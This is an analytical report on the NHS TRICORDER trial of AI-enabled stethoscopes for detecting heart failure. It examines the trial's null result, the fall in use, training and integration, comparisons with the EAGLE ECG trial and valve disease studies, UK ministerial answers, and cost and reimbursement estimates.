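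Some of the press made the same substitution. In a product review, *The EKO CORE 500 Digital Stethoscope With ECG And AI*, Mesko (2026) wrongly describes the multiples as a "system-level outcome" and as a comparison with standard stethoscope examinations. NDTV's *AI-Enabled Stethoscopes May Boost Diagnosis Of Heart Diseases* credits the study to Spanish researchers and opens with an AI-generated summary saying it showed nearly twice as many new heart failure cases. Digital Health did much better, reporting the null result, the false alarms and the drop in use together. However, it wrote that the examinations took place across 205 surgeries in north-west London, when only 96 practices had the device and the trial also included North Wales.

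The more serious disagreement is over what can be concluded about the device from the null result. Patrik Bachtiger, one of the lead researchers, told Imperial that AI stethoscopes can support earlier detection "but only if they are used and properly integrated into everyday clinical workflows". Dougherty and Zurlo largely agree, though Zurlo warns that the comparison of examined patients does not fully reflect the original randomisation. Pillay goes furthest, writing that the technology works and that the gap is "almost entirely an implementation problem".

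The best evidence for this view is EAGLE, a randomised trial. Pillay explains that its software put the result in the ECG report and triggered an alert in the patient's electronic record recommending an echocardiogram. Nearly all the clinicians used it, and diagnoses rose, though the increase was only just statistically significant (odds ratio 1.32, with a confidence interval starting at 1.01). Unlike TRICORDER, EAGLE checked full ECGs, which contain more information than a 15-second trace from one angle. It also counted diagnoses among a few hundred patients per team at most, so unexamined patients diluted the result much less. EAGLE shows that AI can increase diagnoses in primary care when it is built into the records system. Saying "the technology works" assumes that this stethoscope would do the same, which EAGLE did not test.

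Lumley accepts that the difference among examined patients "could be a real benefit", but says there is no longer randomised evidence for it, only a comparison that depends on how similar the researchers could make the two groups. The best reply is that the trial tested one way of supplying the device, with a single training session and no link to the electronic record, and that a limit of 2% across 700,000 people is little evidence for or against a benefit confined to the 1.8% whom GPs examined. This is a fair point about the technology, but it is less useful to an NHS body deciding whether to buy the stethoscopes, because the body would be buying something much closer to what the trial tested.

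In an exchange under his post, Lumley agreed with Klinglmueller that the researchers should probably have made diagnostic accuracy their main outcome. A rise in diagnoses can come from a better test or from more testing. Klinglmueller gave the example of a doctor who has patients roll a die and investigates everyone who rolls a six, which would also find more cases of an uncommon disease.

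## Why use of the device fell, and what training and integration it needs

Use of the AI stethoscope was quite high at first and then fell considerably, according to Philipp Breitbart, a German cardiologist who discussed the Madrid results in heise online's *AI in cardiology*. Digital Health reported that 70% of the 96 practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently by the end of the year, which leaves about 29 that used it regularly. Nearly 40% had stopped altogether, so roughly another 30% still used it occasionally.

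Practices averaged about 11 examinations a month, but use varied widely. The busiest practice made roughly 2,400 recordings over the year, or almost ten every working day. The next four made about 40 a month each, and the other 91 averaged fewer than eight a month.

It is unclear why the busiest practice used the device so much, but incentives are one possible reason. The trial team's 2025 Madrid presentation, *Implementation of an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope in primary care*, has a subtitle that refers to "utilisation and incentive characterisation". The congress listing gives no results, so it does not show whether any practice was rewarded for using the device.

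GPs also give up tools that are meant to save them work. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, a survey about software that writes up consultations, included 240 GPs who were using it and 136 who had stopped. More than a third of those who had tried the software had given it up, close to the share of practices that abandoned the stethoscope. The comparison is loose because one figure is for doctors and the other for practices, but some loss of users seems normal.

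### What the training covered

The trial team planned one training session per practice, in person. In the protocol, Kelshiker and colleagues describe what it would include:

1. The team sets up a stethoscope in each consulting room.
2. Each clinician installs Eko's app on their own smartphone and logs in. The team keeps a record of anyone who declines.
3. They pair every clinician's phone with every stethoscope in the practice.
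4. The trainer demonstrates an examination, including how to record the ECG and read the AI's recommendation.
5. Clinicians learn what to do when the signal is poor.
6. The team explains the local guideline on acting on results. It leaves summary sheets next to the stethoscope in each room, covering the examination, troubleshooting and the guideline.

Much of this is setup. Each practice had about ten users and three to six stethoscopes, so the third step alone meant 30 to 60 pairings. A doctor who joined later or bought a new phone would have had to repeat the installation and pairing, and the protocol does not include a routine second visit.

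After the session, the team planned to email one nominated clinician in each practice every six months, three times in all. The emails would give monthly figures for how many patients had positive results, and what share of them had been referred to a specialist or were receiving recommended drugs. Practices could use these figures to check whether GPs were following up positive results. But the protocol does not list the number of examinations among the figures, so a practice would not necessarily learn that its use of the device was falling. The first email would also have arrived after six months, when some clinicians had probably already lost the habit of using it.

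### Why clinicians stopped

Medcalf reports that Mihir Kelshiker, one of the trial's lead researchers, told Imperial that use fell because the device "added extra steps to routine care" and was not well integrated with electronic health records. The researchers planned to survey clinicians at the end of the trial using the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire on how easy a product is to use. Public summaries of the paper do not give the scores, and Hinze reports only that clinicians cited "workflow barriers".

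The recording is short, but connecting the phone and waiting for the result take up part of an NHS appointment that often lasts only about ten minutes. If the app is not linked to the patient's record, the GP also has to type in the result. The stethoscope needs charging too, although the researchers have not publicly mentioned flat batteries as a problem.

Breitbart says clinicians particularly liked being able to send results directly to the practice's records system. This is hard to reconcile with Kelshiker's account. Perhaps the link worked only in some practices, or clinicians were rating a feature they wanted but did not yet have.

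Poor internet connections probably explain little of the decline in use, because the trial excluded practices that had them. Poor connections could matter more in a wider roll-out.

Both of Kelshiker's reasons concern convenience, but clinicians may also have stopped using the device because it rarely gave them useful information. About two in three people flagged for heart failure turned out not to have it, and every warning created more work. Correct warnings that led to a new diagnosis must have been uncommon. Even if the practices had achieved the 27% rise in diagnoses that the trial was designed to detect, that would have been about 362 extra cases among 972 clinicians, so most clinicians would have found none all year. Better integration would make the device easier to use, but it would not make those cases more common.

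### Why the trial's safeguard did not catch the problem

The practices averaged 11 recordings a month, well above the trial's threshold for concern of five, even though most of them were using the device rarely or not at all by the end of the year. An average across all practices was the wrong measure because a few heavy users could offset low use everywhere else. The 96 practices needed 5,760 recordings over the year to reach the threshold, and the five busiest alone made about 4,300.

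The planned six-month review also came too early. It was due around the end of April 2024, but practices were still joining in late May. If use was highest at the start, the steering committee would have seen higher use than in later months.

It is unclear whether the committee used any of the remedies in the protocol, and public accounts of the trial do not report that any of them worked. Kelshiker's comments suggest that record integration, if anyone attempted it, did not reach every practice.

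The protocol also allowed for interviews with high and low users, which would have been the obvious place to start because the right remedy depends on why clinicians stopped using the device. Repeat training would help those who had forgotten how to use it or had missed the first session. Newer equipment would help if recordings or connections often failed. Moving the stethoscopes would probably have raised the average number of recordings, but it would not have helped the practices that gave them up. Record integration best fits Kelshiker's explanation.

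### What happened when the AI ran automatically

EAGLE, the American trial of AI-read ECGs, avoided the problem of clinicians forgetting to use the device. Its primary care teams came from 45 clinics or hospitals, according to *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021). The AI's results went to 181 clinicians, while 177 others worked as usual. All the patients were having an ECG as part of their routine care, and the software checked it automatically. Naye, Ouellet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review, give further details of how the tool worked. It differed from the stethoscope in several ways:

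| | AI stethoscope (TRICORDER) | AI-read ECG (EAGLE) |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the AI check | The clinician, for each patient | No one; it runs on ECGs from routine care |
| Training | One session in person | A website with videos and answers to common questions |
| How a positive result reaches the clinician | In a phone app during the examination | By email, with a report in the patient's record |
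| Later contact | Planned email to one clinician per practice every six months | Weekly email reminders if the clinician takes no action |
| Effect on diagnoses | No significant increase in heart failure | Low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients, against 1.6% with usual care |

EAGLE's clinicians had less training than TRICORDER's and made little use of it. Barry, Zhu and colleagues (2022) spoke to 29 of them in focus groups and interviews for *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*. The clinicians remembered hearing about the tool but had forgotten the instructions by the time a result arrived. They had no time to read the training packet and could not remember where to find the AI's report.

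Diagnoses rose anyway. NIHR Imperial BRC says the stethoscope will have a significant effect only when doctors use it often and are trained to use it correctly. GPs clearly need some training, since they have to put the device in the right place and get a usable recording. But EAGLE suggests that more training would matter less than removing the need for a busy clinician to start the test.

The tool was also less well integrated than Pillay's commentary on TRICORDER suggested. Barry and colleagues report that security issues, regulations and IT barriers meant the alert came by email rather than in the electronic record. They also found that clinicians rarely opened the report in the record afterwards. This happened even though Yao, McCoy and colleagues had developed the report over several rounds with groups of physicians, as they describe in *Clinical trial design data for electrocardiogram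 artificial intelligence-guided screening* (2019).

Clinicians also complained that the repeated reminders were irritating and left them unsure which alerts they had already dealt with. Results often arrived when the patient was not there, which one clinician said meant an extra half-hour phone call. The stethoscope does better here because the patient is still in the room. The system sent every result to the patient's primary care clinician, even when an emergency department had ordered the ECG, so some clinicians did not know whether they were responsible for acting on it. Others received warnings about patients with known heart disease, and one said that after a couple of these, "I started almost disregarding."

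Barry and colleagues had chosen the five teams that most often followed the AI's advice and the five that did so least often. They found no prominent differences between the themes that clinicians in the two groups raised. Clinicians' complaints may therefore be a poor guide to why some use a tool and others do not. Practices that kept using the stethoscope may likewise have disliked the extra steps as much as the others did, but continued because they had an enthusiastic doctor or more patients with suspicious symptoms.

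Running the AI automatically did not guarantee that clinicians would act on the result. A later Mayo Clinic study found that clinicians varied widely in how often they followed the AI's recommendations. Those who followed them more often were twice as likely to diagnose a low ejection fraction as those who followed them less often. Part of this difference is inevitable, because following the recommendation means ordering the scan that reveals the problem.

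### How far the American evidence applies

The increase in EAGLE was only just statistically significant, and Naye and colleagues rate the trial as having a high risk of bias. Their main concerns about this kind of trial were how and when researchers identified participants and how they measured the outcomes. EAGLE's clinicians also had more cases to find because the trial's target was broader. According to *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, a 2026 review, EAGLE's threshold was an ejection fraction of 50% or less, whereas the stethoscope's is 40% or less.

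One EAGLE result would matter to the NHS, where echocardiograms are scarce. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* notes that the number of scans did not differ significantly between the groups. The extra diagnoses therefore seem to have come mainly from better choices about whom to scan. A second randomised trial, on hospital wards outside cardiology, also found a diagnostic benefit without more scanning overall. Its alerts led doctors to consult cardiologists more often about high-risk patients. Neither trial could show whether earlier diagnosis kept patients out of hospital or helped them live longer.

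Evidence from other AI tools gives some support to automation. Naye and colleagues found 11 studies in primary care. In seven, using the AI added tasks for clinicians, such as checking a dashboard or photographing the eye. Benefits were more consistent for structured tasks, including screening and referral. However, the evidence was weak throughout, and no study reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it.

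Showing clinicians the AI's output may not be enough. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* reviews 54 randomised trials, including 14 of tools that predict risk or support decisions. Ten of those 14 had positive results. In the other four, the AI often interrupted clinicians with alerts that required a response. One of these systems found many more possible missing diagnoses than standard practice, but clinicians accepted few of its alerts and the quality of care did not measurably improve.

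### What a second deployment would have to change

The first change would be to send the result to the patient's record automatically. Hinze quotes Dannii Dougherty of Australia's National Heart Foundation as recommending this, along with targeted use of the device in higher-risk patients. The software would have to match each recording to the right patient, which may be difficult. Even the researchers managed this for only about half of the examined patients, though the missing data from North Wales probably explain part of that.

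Even with a working link, the GP would have to remember the stethoscope and find time to use it. The closest equivalent to EAGLE would be for a nurse or healthcare assistant to make the recording before the GP sees a patient with breathlessness or swollen ankles. This would fit the researchers' advice to use the device only on people with symptoms, but it would take up the nurse's or assistant's time. The records system could instead prompt the GP to use the stethoscope when they enter one of those symptoms, but clinicians may well ignore such prompts, as they have ignored other alerts.

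Training would have to continue after the first visit, to cover new staff and replacement phones. Whoever runs the programme would also need monthly figures on each practice's use of the device. In TRICORDER, a count of practices making fewer than five recordings a month would probably have revealed the fall in use long before the end of the year. Someone could then have asked clinicians at those practices why they had stopped.

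These changes remain untested with this device. In its 2026 press release on the Lancet paper, Eko Health says the trial's findings "have informed expanded use" in south London, Sussex and Wales, but it is unclear whether practices there have better training or a link to the patient record. A further roll-out could test the link with little extra equipment cost. The organisers could give every practice the stethoscopes, connect a randomly chosen half to the records system first, and compare the two halves after a year. They would need to count diagnoses as well as recordings, because practices could use the device much more without detecting more heart failure.

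## February to April 2026: new valve disease studies and the government's answers to Parliament

Shortly after the TRICORDER paper came out, researchers published two more studies of AI stethoscopes, both on valve disease. In both, software recognised more cases than doctors did. Members of both Houses of Parliament also asked ministers about the technology. Most of their questions concerned valve disease, although TRICORDER's main target was heart failure.

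A stethoscope is better suited to valve disease than to heart failure because a faulty valve often makes a sound, but GPs still miss many cases. The University of Cambridge's announcement of one of the studies, *AI stethoscope can help spot 'silent epidemic' of heart valve disease*, estimates that 300,000 people in the UK have severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart for the body. About a third of them do not know it. Surgeons can repair or replace a diseased valve, but without treatment up to 80% of patients with advanced symptoms may die within two years.

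### Two studies of accuracy

On 5 February the European Society of Cardiology (2026) publicised an American study from one of its journals, *Artificial-intelligence-enabled digital stethoscope improves point-of-care screening* (2026). Five days later, McDonald, Gales and colleagues (2026) published the Cambridge study, *Development and validation of AI-Enhanced auscultation for valvular heart disease screening*, in which they tested their own software.

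| | Cambridge study | American study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,767 from UK hospitals and primary care, 263 of them in the test group | 357 from primary care, aged 50 or over and at risk of heart disease |
| Who made the recordings | Cardiologists, cardiac physiologists or research nurses | Study coordinators |
| What counted as disease | At least mild narrowing or moderate leaking on an echocardiogram | Moderate or severe disease on an echocardiogram, with an audible murmur |
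| Software | Sensitivity 72%, specificity 82% | Sensitivity 92.3%, specificity 86.9% |
| Doctors | Sensitivity 62%, specificity 64% (14 GPs listening to the recordings) | Sensitivity 46.2%, specificity 95.6% (primary care providers using an ordinary stethoscope) |

Earlier software mostly detected murmurs. McDonald and colleagues instead trained theirs on echocardiogram results, so that it could learn to recognise sounds that doctors overlook. They used 1,504 patients for training and the other 263 for testing. The software is not Eko's, but staff made some of the recordings with the Eko DUO. Some of the patients came from the 2021 accuracy study in London, and three TRICORDER researchers (Bachtiger, Kelshiker and Peters) co-authored the paper.

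The software was best at detecting the most dangerous disease. It flagged 98% of the 41 test patients with severe aortic stenosis and 94% of the 17 with severe mitral regurgitation, in which blood leaks backwards between the heart's left chambers. Moderate leaks are quieter and harder to detect. The software flagged 75% of patients with moderate mitral regurgitation in the test group, but only 50% when the researchers checked it on the larger training group.

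These results also depended on recording at four places on the chest, for up to 15 seconds each. With all four recordings, the software found 93% of the patients with aortic stenosis of any severity. With only the recording from the pulmonary position, at the upper left edge of the breastbone, it found 68%. TRICORDER's GPs made their single recording at that position. A practice that wanted the Cambridge results would need about a minute of recording, plus time to move the stethoscope and deal with the patient's clothing.

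The comparison with GPs is less impressive than it sounds because the GPs heard the recordings through headphones and knew only the patients' sex, so they could not examine anyone or ask about breathlessness. On the study's measure, which combines sensitivity and specificity, the software beat 13 of the 14 GPs and tied with the other, although the University of Cambridge says it outperformed all of them.

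About 45% of the patients in the Cambridge study had significant valve disease, because the researchers deliberately recruited many of them from hospitals. According to the university, around one in ten people over 65 have it. Among 1,000 people in that age group, 100 would therefore have the disease and 900 would not. If the software were equally accurate for them, it would flag 72 of the 100 and 162 of the 900, so only about three in ten warnings would be correct. McDonald and colleagues also expect sensitivity to be lower in the general population, because fewer people there have severe disease.

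The American study was closer to everyday practice because it recruited patients from three primary care settings. However, its sensitivity figures depend on just 13 patients, of whom the software detected 12 and the doctors detected 6. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the software's 92.3% sensitivity runs from about 64% to almost 100%. The software detected exactly twice as many patients as the doctors did, although the European Society of Cardiology announced that the AI stethoscope "more than doubled" detection.

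Those 13 patients all had a murmur audible on the recording, so the sensitivity figure does not cover patients with valve disease but no audible murmur, whom a GP would also want to find. A review, *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools for the Screening of Structural and Valvular Heart Disease*, cites a much lower sensitivity of 39% for Eko's murmur software in detecting valve disease. Differences in what each study counted as disease may explain part of that gap.

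The lower specificity matters because most patients did not have the disease. If the researchers analysed all 357 patients, the software gave about 45 false alarms and the doctors about 15. Finding six more cases would then mean sending about 30 more people without the disease for a scan, or five for each extra case. That may well be worthwhile for a serious, treatable condition, if the scans are available.

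The doctors did not use the AI stethoscope themselves. Hinze quotes Dannii Dougherty of Australia's National Heart Foundation as saying that this makes it unclear how well the device would work in routine GP consultations. Dougherty also called for independent research, because several of the study's authors were current or former employees of the company that developed the stethoscope.

### Why these studies cannot answer TRICORDER's question

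Both studies measured how often software gives the right answer once someone has made a recording. TRICORDER tested whether giving GPs the stethoscopes leads to earlier diagnosis, according to Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust's *AI stethoscope rolled out to GP clinics in north west London*, published at the launch. For that, a GP has to use the stethoscope on the right patient, get a usable recording and act on the result, and the patient then has to get a scan. The diagnosis must also be one that the GP would not otherwise have made.

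A hypothetical example shows how much of the potential benefit can be lost in practice. Suppose 100 patients in an area have undiagnosed valve disease, and GPs use the AI stethoscope on ten of them. At the sensitivity in the American study, the software would flag about nine. If the GPs would otherwise have listened to the same ten patients themselves, they would have caught four or five. The device would therefore add four or five cases out of 100, or fewer if some patients never have the scan. More accurate software could add only about one more.

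The American study avoided most of these losses by having coordinators examine every participant. In TRICORDER, clinicians examined at most 1.8% of their practices' patients, and diagnoses of valve disease did not rise significantly. The two results are compatible. Accuracy studies can rule out devices that do not work and estimate the most that a good one could achieve. The University of Cambridge's announcement says the researchers want further trials in GP settings before any general roll-out.

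### The pharmacy proposal

Some MPs were asking for a roll-out before TRICORDER's results came out. In February 2025 the Labour MP Gill Furniss tabled a motion calling on the government to champion digital stethoscopes and AI tools in routine care for valve disease. The UK Parliament page (2025) lists 14 signatures, only one of them added after the Lancet paper.

Another idea was to have pharmacists do the checks. Wilmington Healthcare's *Increasing detection of heart valve disease in Farnborough PCN using auscultation AI* (2023) describes a pilot in one pharmacy, supported by a grant from Edwards Lifesciences, a maker of replacement heart valves. The pharmacist used a different AI stethoscope, eMurmur, on 86 people who were over 75 or had conditions such as diabetes or high blood pressure. It detected a murmur in 39, who were referred for an echocardiogram. Eight had moderate or severe valve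 disease, nine had mild disease and 22 had trivial disease or none.

The pharmacy referred 70% more patients with valve disease than local GPs did (17 against 10), according to the report. But it also referred more people in total, and the share of referred patients with at least mild disease was almost the same (44% for the pharmacy and 42% for the GPs). A larger share of the pharmacy's referrals had moderate or severe disease (21% against 8%), although its patients were on average almost 13 years older. Since the pharmacist referred only people with a murmur, the pilot could not show how many cases the device missed.

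In July 2025 an MP asked the government what it was doing to support AI stethoscope checks for murmurs in community pharmacies, and how much money it had allocated. The health minister Karin Smyth replied on 22 July, according to *Heart Diseases* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. She described TRICORDER, which was taking place in general practices, and its £1.2 million in funding, but did not mention pharmacies.

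Smyth also cited a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 80% in the answer. Those figures are for heart failure, although the MP had asked about murmurs. They come from the 2021 study's statistical model, not from the single recording that TRICORDER's GPs made. Smyth contrasted the device with routine tests that are "invasive and expensive", but an echocardiogram is not invasive.

### The answers after the Lancet paper

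In a short House of Lords debate on 12 March 2026, Baroness Merron, a junior health minister, answered questions about valve disease and said, "We are upping our game here by bringing in AI-assisted stethoscopes" (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 12th March 2026*, 2026). She did not say where or when the stethoscopes would be introduced, or how many there would be.

Lord Kakkar, who chairs King's Health Partners, a group of hospitals and a university in south London, then raised TRICORDER. He said the trial had shown a doubling of heart failure diagnoses, but that "subsequent to the trial, the diagnostic rate did not increase". In fact, the lack of an increase was the trial's main result, and the doubling came from the less reliable comparison of examined patients. Kakkar still reasonably concluded that the NHS would need to invest in training and new ways of working, and asked whether the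 government was funding this. Merron agreed that implementation mattered and said training was "certainly a part of that", but did not say whether there was any money for it. Neither mentioned the extension that the researchers had announced for south London.

Merron had also told the Lords that using a stethoscope was the way to make an early, initial diagnosis of valve disease. But in another answer on Parallel Parliament, the government reported NHS England's assessment that listening with a stethoscope is not sensitive enough to establish whether someone has valve disease or how serious it is. That could be an argument for adding AI, though the government did not make it in that answer.

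On 15 April, Merron answered a written question from Lord Cromwell about what assessment the government had made of digital stethoscopes in primary care for diagnosing valve disease earlier. In two sentences, Merron agreed that assessing such technologies is important and said that the NIHR had funded two trials in England (Parallel Parliament, *Heart Valve Disease*, 2026). Merron did not name the trials, give their results or say what the government had concluded from them. One is presumably TRICORDER, and the other could be the 2021 accuracy study or the Cambridge study, which the NIHR partly funded. The TRICORDER paper had been out for more than two months by then, so Merron could have given its main result.

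Eight days later Merron answered a Lords member's question about how the government would make sure that technologies for identifying murmurs in general practice and pharmacies had clear commissioning guidance and sustainable reimbursement. In the reply, published in Parallel Parliament's *Heart Diseases* (2026), Merron referred to ICBs, the forthcoming CVD framework and a price list called the Drug Tariff, but did not promise guidance on AI stethoscopes or a payment for using them.

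On 29 April, Merron answered a question about AI tools for diagnosing heart disease early and how the government was supporting their safe adoption. According to Parallel Parliament's *Cardiovascular Diseases* (2026), Merron said the government was "actively deploying" AI across the NHS for this purpose. Merron listed digital stethoscope recordings among the tools it was supporting, alongside AI for echocardiograms and ECGs. The answer included no locations, numbers or budget, so it is unclear whether "deploying" referred to the stethoscopes left over from the trial, the extension to three more areas or something else.

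In its 29 April answer, the government also said that its checks follow NICE's evidence standards for digital health products and ensure that AI tools are clinically validated. The answer does not mention TRICORDER's result, although the researchers had designed the trial to meet those standards and its result was the kind of evidence these checks require.

Other answers from the same weeks suggest that AI stethoscopes were not central to the government's plans for valve disease. When an MP asked about a national strategy for early detection, the reply of 31 March on Parallel Parliament referred to the CVD framework and blood pressure checks in pharmacies. On 29 April, the day of the "actively deploying" answer, Merron also answered a question about how the government was making GPs more aware of valve disease. That reply, also on Parallel Parliament, mentioned a new referral form and a faster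 treatment pathway for severe aortic stenosis, but not AI stethoscopes. Another health minister, Zubir Ahmed, was the most cautious. Asked on 16 April about Britain's place in AI heart diagnostics, Ahmed said that any NHS adoption was subject to robust evaluation, according to Parallel Parliament.

None of these answers amounts to a roll-out plan, which would at least specify which practices or pharmacies would get the stethoscopes, when, and who would pay. Merron could have discussed the null result in March and April 2026, but Smyth could not have done so in July 2025 because the researchers had not yet announced it. The government came closest in its reply to Kakkar, where it accepted that the difficulty was putting the device into practice, but it did not say what it would do differently.

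### How the NHS could pay for AI stethoscopes

The Drug Tariff is the least promising of the three routes in the 23 April answer. It is published monthly and sets out what the NHS pays pharmacies in England and Wales. Merron said a manufacturer could apply to have a device listed if it was suitable for prescribing in primary or community care. Pharmacies could then dispense it and the company would be reimbursed.

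That arrangement is meant for things patients take home. *Part IX of the Drug Tariff Application Guidance* (2025), from NHSBSA, the NHS body that runs the list, covers products such as dressings, stoma bags and blood glucose strips. The listed price is what a pharmacy is reimbursed for supplying the product to a patient, according to a separate NHSBSA guide (2024). An AI stethoscope stays in the consulting room, where a clinician uses it on many patients, so a GP would have no reason to prescribe one.

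If a new device is innovative and meets an unmet need but has limited evidence, NHSBSA can list it temporarily for at least two years while the company collects more data. Officials then review the device and can remove it, extend the temporary listing or make the listing permanent. This option might suit a heart monitor that patients use at home, but it would not solve the problem for a stethoscope that belongs to the practice.

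Listing the device in the Drug Tariff would not pay pharmacists to examine anyone either. The Tariff also sets fees for NHS services, as NHS Innovation Service's *Commissioning and adoption* explains, so it could cover examinations if the NHS first commissioned a service. The NHS already commissions blood pressure checks, and Merron told the Lords in March that pharmacies had carried out nearly 4.2 million of them since October 2021. The 23 April answer describes the blood pressure service but does not suggest adding murmur checks to it or creating a similar one.

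ICBs are a more realistic source of money, since they already plan and pay for local services. An ICB could buy stethoscopes for its practices, pay pharmacies for checks and arrange the extra echocardiograms, or it could do none of these. According to the 23 April answer, ICBs will strengthen their understanding of AI and other technology in the services they commission, which leaves each board to judge the TRICORDER evidence for itself.

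The boards were also only just starting to work in the way the answer described. In its *Strategic commissioning framework*, published in November 2025, NHS England asked them to start adopting a new approach to planning and buying care in 2026/27, with a support programme from April 2026. The approach is meant to focus ICBs on the long-term needs of their populations. Digital Health's *Digital transformation central to new ICB commissioning framework* reports that technology and data are central to the framework. Orlowski (2026) is sceptical in *Strategic commissioning*, calling this the fifth substantial attempt in three decades to make commissioning drive NHS reform. Even if this attempt succeeds, an ICB that wants better detection of heart disease could reasonably spend the money on blood tests or scans rather than AI stethoscopes.

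Merron said the CVD framework, the government's national plan for heart disease and stroke in England, would identify current and emerging innovations, so it could have given ICBs the clear direction that the answers lacked. The government had promised it for spring 2026 but did not publish it until 7 July. MPs were still waiting for it when they debated early deaths from heart disease on 2 July, as Westminster Brief's *Heart Disease and Stroke* (2026) records. Stuart Andrew, the shadow health secretary, called listening with a stethoscope "a simple and low-cost first step" and asked whether the framework would explicitly include valve disease.

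## What wider use would cost and what it could save

An examination with an ordinary stethoscope costs the NHS little beyond the GP's time. The AI stethoscope adds the cost of equipment, software and follow-up tests, but the trial team expected it to save money overall. At the launch, Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust quoted Bachtiger and Kelshiker as saying that it could save £2,400 per patient by removing the potential need for an emergency room visit. In the protocol, Kelshiker and colleagues gave the saving as £2,500 when a patient is diagnosed with heart failure in the community, so it does not apply to every patient examined.

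### Where the £2,400 comes from

The protocol takes its £2,500 from an earlier study by the same group, and the £2,400 is probably the same estimate rounded down. *Survival and health economic outcomes in heart failure diagnosed at hospital admission* (Bachtiger, Kelshiker and colleagues, 2023) used north-west London records to study 34,208 people first diagnosed with heart failure between 2015 and 2020. Of these, 68% were diagnosed during a hospital stay.

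The researchers matched 8,582 patients diagnosed in hospital with 8,582 diagnosed in the community. The two groups were similar in age, sex, deprivation, other illnesses and the cost of their care before diagnosis. They then added up what the NHS spent on each patient after diagnosis, for any illness. Median follow-up was 29 months, so the saving is spread over more than two years.

| Average cost per patient | Diagnosed in the community | Diagnosed in hospital | Difference |
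|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency admissions | £8,714 | £10,804 | +£2,090 |
| Planned admissions | £3,755 | £4,407 | +£652 |
| Emergency department | £419 | £472 | +£53 |
| Outpatient care | £4,901 | £5,341 | +£440 |
| Primary care | £9,508 | £8,759 | −£749 |
| Total | £27,298 | £29,783 | +£2,485 |

Most of the £2,485 cost difference comes from emergency admissions. Only £53 comes from emergency department visits, so the explanation given at the launch was wrong. Costs varied widely between patients. The paper gives no confidence interval for the difference, but its standard deviations imply a 95% interval of roughly £1,560 to £3,410.

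A bigger problem is that the hospital patients may have been sicker. Bachtiger and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, because diagnosis codes rarely show how severe heart failure is. Before matching, about 80% of the hospital group had heart failure recorded only as a secondary diagnosis. Many of them were probably in hospital mainly for something else, such as pneumonia, so an earlier heart failure diagnosis might not have kept them out. In others, a heart attack may have caused the heart failure, leaving nothing for a GP to find beforehand.

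Early deaths bias the estimate in the other direction, because patients who die sooner have less time to run up costs. The death rate over the first two years was 22% lower in the community group, although by six years there was no clear difference. The hospital group cost about 14% more per month of follow-up, compared with 9% more in total. But more severe illness in the hospital group could explain both the extra deaths and the extra costs, so £2,485 is probably still too high an estimate of what an earlier diagnosis would save.

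### Why diagnoses have to move out of hospital

The saving applies only to patients who would otherwise have been diagnosed in hospital. In an example from Bachtiger and colleagues, cutting the share of 10,000 new patients diagnosed in hospital from 70% to 60% would move 1,000 diagnoses out of hospital and save about £2.5 million.

If the device instead finds heart failure that nobody would have diagnosed for years, the NHS starts paying for treatment sooner. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted echocardiography analysis and reporting to support the diagnosis* (Rahim, Chong and colleagues, 2025), an assessment of heart-scan software for NICE, lists the relevant NHS costs. In the first year, a patient with a reduced ejection fraction typically has two GP appointments (£45 each), two cardiology appointments (£164 each) and ten visits to a specialist nurse (£31 each). With about £63 for the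 older standard drugs, the total is roughly £790. The treatment may well be worth this cost, because it can extend the patient's life.

In TRICORDER, Kelshiker and colleagues found no difference in community or hospital diagnoses, so the trial provides no evidence of this kind of saving.

In 2024, NHS Digital projected that AI stethoscopes could save £100 million nationally. It did not explain its calculation or say how many years it covered, but one set of figures gives almost exactly that total. Bachtiger and colleagues put new cases of heart failure in the UK at 60,000 a year. If 70% of those patients are diagnosed in hospital and £2,400 could be saved on each, the total is £100.8 million. If NHS Digital did calculate it this way, it assumed that the stethoscope would eliminate hospital diagnosis of heart failure.

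The true number of new cases is probably higher, which makes the projection less extreme. British Heart Foundation's *New AI tool uses GP records to identify those most likely* gives 200,000 a year, while applying the rate in TRICORDER's practices to the whole country suggests about 145,000. Lawson and colleagues found that 44% of diagnoses in England between 2000 and 2021 came during an unplanned admission, which would be about 64,000 a year on the lower estimate. Saving £100 million a year would still require making about 40,000 of those diagnoses in the community instead.

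### The trial's cost analysis

TRICORDER should provide better evidence than the matched study. Its protocol lists a "cost-consequence differential" for heart failure, atrial fibrillation and valve disease among the secondary endpoints. This type of analysis reports costs alongside health outcomes without combining them into a single measure of value.

As of early December 2026, the researchers do not appear to have published this analysis. The Lancet paper's abstract gives no cost results and does not mention costs among the secondary endpoints, although the protocol said further papers would report secondary outcomes. A large saving is unlikely because diagnoses did not move out of hospital. The analysis could still show whether practices with the device ordered more blood tests and scans, and what those cost.

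### What practices would have to buy

The stethoscope itself is fairly cheap. According to Venacava's *Eko DUO Portable ECG + Digital Electronic Stethoscope*, a British retail listing, the model used in the trial costs £249.99 before VAT and has a two-year warranty. At that price, the three to six devices that each practice received would cost about £750 to £1,500. Venacava's *Eko CORE 500™ Digital Stethoscope* lists the newer CORE 500 at £399.99 before VAT. NHS buyers have to contact the retailer for their prices. They can also buy through a framework agreement that covers electronic stethoscopes and "associated software". Its description on Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, gives quality criteria but no unit prices.

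The software price is harder to establish. Eko Health's *Plans for Providers* lists its Eko+ membership for American clinicians at $119.99 a year. The company has also announced the launch of Eko+ in the UK, where a reseller's listing, Desertcart's *CORE 500 Digital Stethoscope*, gives the price as £119.99. Eko+ covers murmurs and atrial fibrillation but not low ejection fraction, the main reason for the trial.

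Eko Health sells its software for detecting low ejection fraction as part of Sensora, a package for health systems. It sells Sensora through its sales team and charges per user per month, but does not publish the price. Each American licence includes three CORE 500s, three iPads, training, technical support and an optional link to patient records. In the American package, the low ejection fraction software works only on the CORE 500, so a health service might not be able to buy the cheaper model used in the trial and add the current software.

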